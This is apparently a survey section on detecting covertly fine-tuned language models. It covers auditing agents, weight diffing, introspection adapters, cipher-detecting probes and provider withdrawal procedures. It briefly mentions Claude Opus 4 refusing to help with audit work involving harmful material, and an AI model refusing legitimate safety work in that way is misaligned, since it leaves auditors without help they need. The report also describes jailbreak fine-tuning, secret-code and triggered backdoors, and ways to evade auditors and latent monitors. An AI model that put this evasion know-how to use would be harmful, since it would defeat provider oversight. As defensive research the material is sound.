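The hard part of auditing a covertly fine-tuned model is knowing what to ask it. The model may refuse every plainly stated harmful request and answer only requests that follow some pattern in its training data. An auditor therefore learns most by using the data and the model together, looking for suspicious patterns in the data and then testing them on the model.

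### What an auditor can compare

A provider has the training file, the original model and the fine-tuned model, which allow several comparisons.

| Comparison | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The training file and the new model's answers | Harmful answers to requests that imitate the file | The auditor has to understand the file |
| Both models' answers to the same questions | Lost refusals and new habits | Misses behavior that the questions don't trigger |
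| Both models' weights | The directions in which training changed the model most | Hard to translate into behavior |
| Both models' internal activations | Changes that don't show in ordinary answers | Needs a trained detector or a skilled interpreter |

The perplexity detector for test-time training is a version of the second comparison. An outside auditor may have less access than a provider. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) considers an auditor who can only query both models and see their next-token probabilities. The auditor starts with a list of tasks that an attacker might have poisoned, and the method assumes that the poisoned task is on the list.

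### An agent that audits fine-tuning jobs

In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) gave this work to a language model that could use tools. The agent investigates a fine-tuning job for as many turns as it likes, then gives it a risk score from 0 to 10. The provider flags the job if the score reaches a chosen threshold. The agent had six tools:

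- It can read the training file one example at a time.
- It can have a smaller model summarize the whole file in chunks and report anything suspicious.
- It can put the same question to the original and fine-tuned models.
- It can run a standard test of 330 harmful requests.
- It can adapt that test to the suspected attack, for instance by adding the standing instructions from the training file.
- It can write and run Python code.

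The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's service to produce eight malicious models. Two learned to stop refusing under particular standing instructions. One used the obedient persona from 2023, and the other discussed safety rules and then answered anyway. Two more learned secret codes for harmful requests and answers. A fifth trained on a file in which only 1% of the examples taught the obedient persona. Of the remaining three, one trained on insecure code, one on insecure code tied to a trigger, and one on number sequences from a misaligned teacher model.

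Five harmless models served as controls. Each was trained on general instructions (Alpaca), helpful conversations (HelpSteer), questions about proteins and disease, text in Kashmiri, or insecure code that the customer openly requested for teaching. The agent audited each of the 13 models 20 times with each set of tools, and the whole study included over 1,400 audits.

OpenAI's moderation tool flagged nothing in most of the attack files. It did flag 10.75% of the harmless HelpSteer conversations, which the researchers had used to hide the persona examples, but none of the persona examples.

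### Safety tests that miss the attack

The agent's written reports show why a standard safety test isn't enough. The table gives the share of harmful requests each model answered in a single audit, first with ordinary prompts and then with prompts adapted to the attack.

| Model | Ordinary prompts | Adapted prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Obedient persona | 10.0% | 84.0% |
| Discusses the rules, then answers | 0.7% | 31.3% |
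| Persona hidden in 1% of the file | 2.3% | 51.0% |
| Insecure code with a trigger | 6.3% | 40.3% |
| One of the two secret codes | 14.3% | 34.7% |
| Harmless general instructions | 7.3% | – |

The original GPT-4.1 scored 5.3% with ordinary prompts. Two malicious versions, in the second and third rows, scored lower, while the version trained on harmless instructions scored higher. A provider relying on this test would have rejected the harmless model before either of the malicious ones. These are single measurements, and the agent judged some of the harmful answers, such as investment advice, to be borderline.

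OpenAI blocks a fine-tuned model from release if too many of its answers fail in any of 13 safety categories, and tells the customer which categories the model failed. This test and similar ones, such as Microsoft's, can catch a model that openly stops refusing harmful requests, but the existing checks missed all eight malicious models in the study.

### What the agent caught

The study's main result is a detection rate of 56.2% at a 1% false positive rate, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent. The table shows how detection varied with the tools and the false positive rate the provider accepts.

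| Tools | No false positives | 1% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Standard harm test | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training file | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| File and questions | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| File, questions and adapted test | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| The same, plus summaries | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| The same, plus summaries and Python | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

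An agent that could only question the models did little better than chance because it didn't know what to ask. Access to the file helped much more, and the adapted test more than doubled detection at the 1% rate.

The 56.2% detection rate depends heavily on allowing one false alarm. Each tool set was used in only 100 audits of harmless models, so a 1% false positive rate means one false alarm. Raising the threshold enough to remove it cuts detection to 6.2%. Without Python, detection is 4.2% at the 1% false positive rate, but at the 5% rate Python makes almost no difference. The most likely explanation is that a few high scores for harmless models moved the threshold. A provider might prefer the agent with the file, questions and adapted test, which caught 45.3% without a false alarm.

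The agent caught every kind of attack at least once. It often identified the two attacks that relied on standing instructions and could explain how they worked. It usually gave the model with a trigger one of the highest scores, perhaps because its training data included papers about such "sleeper agents". It missed the persona examples hidden in a large file until it could summarize the whole file.

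The agent also worked out both secret codes from the training examples and used them to question the model. The researchers describe this as a new ability since the first covert attack of this kind in 2024. The agent found one code harder because it had to keep track of more text. Subliminal learning was the hardest attack to detect. When the agent did flag a model trained this way, it often did so because the curt instructions in the file looked like a jailbreak.

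Running several audits of the same job improved detection. In one version, ten agents audited the job, and another agent read their reports, investigated further and gave the final score. When the agents had only the training file and questions, this raised detection without false positives from 5.6% to 49.4%. Anthropic researchers had seen a similar gain in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, where one agent found a model's hidden goal 13% of the time and many agents together found it 42% of the time.

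A single audit with the file and questions cost about $1 and took several minutes, while the average fine-tuning job in the study cost $120. The ten-agent version would cost at least ten times as much as a single audit, which is still under a tenth of the price of a job. The researchers didn't use Claude Opus 4 as the agent because its safeguards made it refuse to work with some of the harmful material. Stronger models have since been released, but an agent that is better at finding weaknesses may also find more of them in harmless models.

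### Harmless training that weakens refusals

Some of the false positives reflected real problems in the models. The Kashmiri model sometimes answered harmful requests in Kashmiri, though mostly incoherently. The protein model answered questions about biological weapons that the original model refused, as long as the questions resembled its training data. The model trained on insecure code for teaching also wrote insecure code without being asked.

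The study counts these models as harmless, and a high score for them as an error, because nobody trained them to do harm. But a provider should probably not release a protein assistant that helps with weapons, even if it has no reason to close the account of the researcher who trained it.

An audit can also miss milder damage. In one audit, the Alpaca model answered a lightly disguised harmful request that the original refused. In another, the agent scored the same model 2 and judged its safeguards intact. A single score can't measure both how much a model's refusals have weakened and whether the customer intended it, so a provider should ask the agent for a separate score for each.

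### What a flag means in practice

Suppose a service runs 10,000 fine-tuning jobs and 10 of them are malicious. This rate is an assumption, since no provider publishes the real one. With the study's main result, the expected numbers are:

| | Malicious | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 5.6 | 99.9 |
| Passed | 4.4 | 9,890.1 |

The chance that a flagged job is malicious is

$$\frac{d\pi}{d\pi+f(1-\pi)}=\frac{0.562\times 0.001}{0.562\times 0.001+0.01\times 0.999}\approx 5.3\%$$

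where $\pi$ is the share of malicious jobs, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false positive rate. About 19 of every 20 flagged customers would be innocent. A pass means little as well, because it only lowers the chance that a job is malicious from 0.1% to 0.04%.

The result depends heavily on $f$. One false alarm in 100 independent audits would be compatible with a true rate as high as about 5.4%. At that rate, the service would get about 540 false alarms, and only 1% of flagged jobs would be malicious. Even this range is too optimistic, because the 100 audits covered only five models and so measured how consistently the agent treats those five. A real service would receive thousands of different kinds of file.

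### What the second review has to do

A second review of the flagged jobs has to be much more selective than the first. Suppose it confirms 90% of the malicious jobs that reach it, or about 5. For half of the confirmed jobs to be malicious, the review can wrongly confirm at most 5% of the harmless ones. For nine in ten to be malicious, the limit is about 0.6%.

A second audit of a job needs different evidence from the first. If the two audits erred independently, two flags would raise the chance of malice from 5.3% to 76%. But an agent that mistakes protein research for a weapons project will probably do so again, so rerunning it wouldn't raise the chance that much.

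A reviewer can begin by running the prompts that produced harmful answers in the agent's report on both the fine-tuned model and the original. If both models give similar answers, fine-tuning didn't cause the problem. The reviewer then has to judge whether the answers would help someone do harm or are merely incoherent. Comparing the fine-tuned model with one trained on similar data from a trusted customer would show whether the change in behavior is normal for that kind of work.

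The customer's intent matters only at this point. A secret code with no business purpose is strong evidence of an attack, while a general loss of refusals is not. A customer who has weakened a model by accident needs an explanation and a chance to retrain it with safety examples. At an hour per review, one person could check the 106 flagged jobs in about 13 working days, which is manageable for a large provider.

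### Looking inside the model

An auditor with access to the weights doesn't have to guess the right question. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, subtract the original weights from the fine-tuned ones and split the difference into separate directions:

$$W_{new}-W_{orig}=\sum_i s_i\,u_i v_i^\top$$

Each $u_i$ is a direction that the layer can add to the model's internal activity, $v_i$ is the input pattern that triggers it, and $s_i$ is its strength. The strongest directions correspond to newly learned behavior, so a monitor can check whether a request activates them, without needing training data. A provider that uses LoRA has few directions to check, because an adapter with two columns in $B$ produces at most two per layer.

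*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) reports that this monitor stopped up to 100% of triggered requests on some models with backdoors, with a false positive rate below 1%. A second method averages the difference between the two models' activations on the first few tokens of unrelated text, and an agent then tries to describe what the model learned. Researchers had tested that method on models with false facts or unusual habits, but not on triggered backdoors, so the published results don't show which method is better. Parekh claims that internal activity can reveal harmful data at levels too low for checks on a model's answers to detect, but tested this only with synthetic medical advice.

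A more direct approach is to train the model to describe itself. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, made hundreds of copies of Llama 3.3 70B, each with an adapter $\Delta_i$ that gave it a known behavior $b_i$. They then trained one further adapter $A$ to make every copy report its own behavior when asked:

$$\min_A\; -\sum_i \log P_{M+\Delta_i+A}(b_i\mid q)$$

Here $M$ is the original model and $q$ is a general question about unusual behavior. The auditor can attach $A$ to a new fine-tuned model and ask $q$ without seeing the training data.

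This came closest to replicating the agent's results on covert attacks. The researchers trained nine models with different secret codes. A second program reduced each model's self-reports to the five most likely behaviors, and one of the five was correct in 57.8% of trials. Seven of the nine models were identified at least once. The adapter's output indicated that a model would comply with harmful requests, but never mentioned the code.

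The 57.8% happens to be close to the agent's 56.2%, but Shenoy and colleagues gave no false positive rate for this test. False reports are a concern. In a separate test, the adapter reported deliberate hiding of abilities in 33.0% of answers about two models that did this, but also in 15.8% of answers about other models.

The way an attacker trains a model also affects how easy it is to audit. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 models with hidden behaviors and trained them not to confess. Models that learned the behavior from documents describing it were easier to audit than those that learned it from example conversations. An investigating agent with the introspection adapter found the behavior 59% of the time, versus 53% with the next-best tool. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reports large gains from comparing weights on the document-trained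 models but almost none on those trained on conversations. The harder case matters more to providers because customers of a fine-tuning API mostly upload conversations.

### Attackers who know about the audit

Few of these results involve an attacker who tries to fool the auditor. Egler and colleagues tried to distract their agent with irrelevant training examples and failed, but they expect a more skilled attacker could succeed. An attacker might also use text in the training file to tell the agent that the data are safe. The provider can reduce this risk by having one model read the file and a second model, which never sees the file, judge the fine-tuned model's answers.

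Two papers report attacks on methods that inspect a model's internals. *Symmetry Defeats Auditing* (2026) describes how someone who can edit a model's weights can hide a malicious change from an introspection adapter. This is a greater threat to people who download models from strangers than to a hosted service, whose customers can't edit weights directly. *LLMs Learn to Evade Latent Monitors from Prior Feedback Alone* (2026) reports that a fine-tuned model evaded detectors of its internal activity, which caught only 4% of cases, or 15% after the researchers refitted them to that model.

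### Checking requests after release

The provider gets another chance to detect an attack when someone uses the model. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (Youstra et al., 2025) introduces CIFR, a benchmark for this stage. It contains models trained on harmless data and models that learned to answer harmful requests in secret codes, all based on Llama 3.1 70B. Some codes appear only in the final test, to show whether a defense works on new codes. Smaller models couldn't reason well enough in the codes for the attack to work, so this threat may grow as models improve.

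Their defense is a probe, a very simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations instead of its text. In its usual form, it computes

$$p(x)=\sigma\big(w\cdot h(x)+b\big)$$

where $h(x)$ is the list of activations at the last token of the request in one layer, $w$ and $b$ are values learned from labeled examples, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability of harm. The idea is that the model has to decode a request to answer it, so the activations may reveal a meaning that the text hides. The probe adds almost no computing cost.

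Youstra and colleagues trained one probe on activations from several harmless and malicious models. The table gives the share of coded harmful requests that each method detected.

| Codes | Probe | Separate model as monitor | Fine-tuned model checks itself | Moderation tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four codes used in training the probe | 100% | 45.8% to 100% | 87.4% to 99.9% | 0% |
| New code from a familiar family | 96.8% | 100% | 99.7% | 0% |
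| Another new code | 99.3% | 80.7% | 88.5% | 0.2% |
| Code from an unseen family | 99.5% | 100% | 99.7% | 0% |

The paper's claim of over 99% detection accuracy holds for six of the seven codes. The probe's performance depended heavily on the variety of codes in its training data. A probe trained only on plain text did poorly, and adding one family of codes improved it greatly. The self-check also did well, but a provider can't trust it because an attacker could train the model to approve its own harmful requests.

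The test doesn't show whether the probe detects harm or only the use of a code. The test included only harmful requests for the malicious models, so a probe that flagged every coded request would also score 100%. Such a probe would still be useful, unless an honest customer had a reason to use codes. One result suggests that the probe does detect harm. When the researchers shifted the model's activations along the directions the probe had learned, the model became willing to answer a plainly worded harmful request.

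They also found about 100 independent directions that each predicted harm almost perfectly. This gives a provider many possible probes, but any single probe may miss harm that shows up in another direction. Youstra and colleagues didn't test the probe against attackers who knew about it, or against the attack by Davies and colleagues that hides answers in harmless-looking text. Davies and colleagues argue that the limit on pointwise screening applies to single requests and answers as well as training examples.

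### Why 99% and 56.2% are not comparable

It would be a mistake to conclude from these figures that probes work almost twice as well as auditing agents. They measure different things.

| | Auditing agent | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| What it judges | A whole fine-tuning job | One request |
| When | Before release | During use |
| Attacks | Eight, of several kinds | Secret codes only |
| Preparation | General instructions, no examples of attacks | Training on labeled examples of similar attacks |
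| What it sees | The file and both models' answers | Internal activations |
| Models | Three closed OpenAI models | One open model |
| Headline figure | Detection at a 1% false positive rate | Share of harmful requests detected |

The most important difference is that the agent judges a whole fine-tuning job, while the probe judges each request. If a probe wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless requests, and the provider suspended a model after one flag, it would suspend 63% of honest customers' models within their first thousand requests. The provider would have to wait for several flags before suspending a model, and nobody has measured how well that works. The agent's figure includes attacks, such as subliminal learning, that the probe was not tested on. The two methods work at different stages, so a provider can use both.

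### Watching accounts and widening access slowly

OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes how the company monitors requests to GPT-5 and later models. OpenAI sorts requests by risk, and an organization that repeatedly sends high-risk ones gets an error and a warning by e-mail. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, OpenAI cuts off the organization's access to the model. It can also delay an answer to run more checks.

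A business can label each request with an identifier for the person who sent it, so that OpenAI can block that person instead of the whole business. The identifiers are optional, and OpenAI can't currently undo such a block. The business also has to stop blocked people from opening new accounts.

These measures work better against a few abusive users of a popular application than against an attacker who has fine-tuned a private model. Seven days is a long time for an attacker who needs only a dozen answers. OpenAI says the blocks currently cover suspicious biology and chemistry, which leaves out most of the harms in the fine-tuning studies. It also describes the classifiers only for GPT-5 and later, while its guide to supervised fine-tuning lists only GPT-4.1 models. The published rules therefore don't establish that the same classifiers monitor customers' fine-tuned models.

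Staged access would limit what an attacker gets before anyone notices. A provider could release a new fine-tuned model with a low daily limit, check a large share of its traffic, and raise the limit once enough requests have passed the checks. If a monitor has a 20% chance of catching each harmful answer it checks, and it checks all traffic, four harmful answers get through on average before the first alarm. If it checks only a tenth of the traffic, the average rises to 49. A patient attacker could send harmless requests until the limit rises, so some checking has to continue afterwards.

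A borderline audit score is more suspicious if the same account has had several files rejected, or if the requests sent to its model look nothing like the training data. But an honest customer who regularly uploads unusual files will also be flagged repeatedly, so the provider should record the outcome of each review, not just the number of flags.

### Withdrawing a model

OpenAI tests fine-tuned models before release and can block those that fail. For problems that emerge later, it describes blocking users and organizations, but not a procedure for withdrawing a single fine-tuned model. Providers need such a procedure so that they can withdraw a bad model without closing the account of an honest customer whose data someone else poisoned.

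Withdrawal has to cover every copy the customer can use. OpenAI saves a full copy of the model after each pass through the training data and keeps the last three. If the provider disabled only the final version, an earlier copy or a model fine-tuned from it might behave the same way. The provider therefore needs a record of the training files and earlier models used to make each model. The record also lets it find other models trained on a file that later turns out to be poisoned.

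The customer's product may depend on the model, so the provider should have a replacement ready, such as the last version that passed an audit or the original model. Removing a LoRA adapter takes only moments, but the provider can't take back answers the model has already given.

Models that passed an older audit should be audited again when auditing methods improve, especially if they can remain available after the fine-tuning service ends, as OpenAI's can. A basic audit costs about a dollar, so re-auditing 10,000 models would cost about $10,000. Reviewing the models that the agent flags would take additional time.
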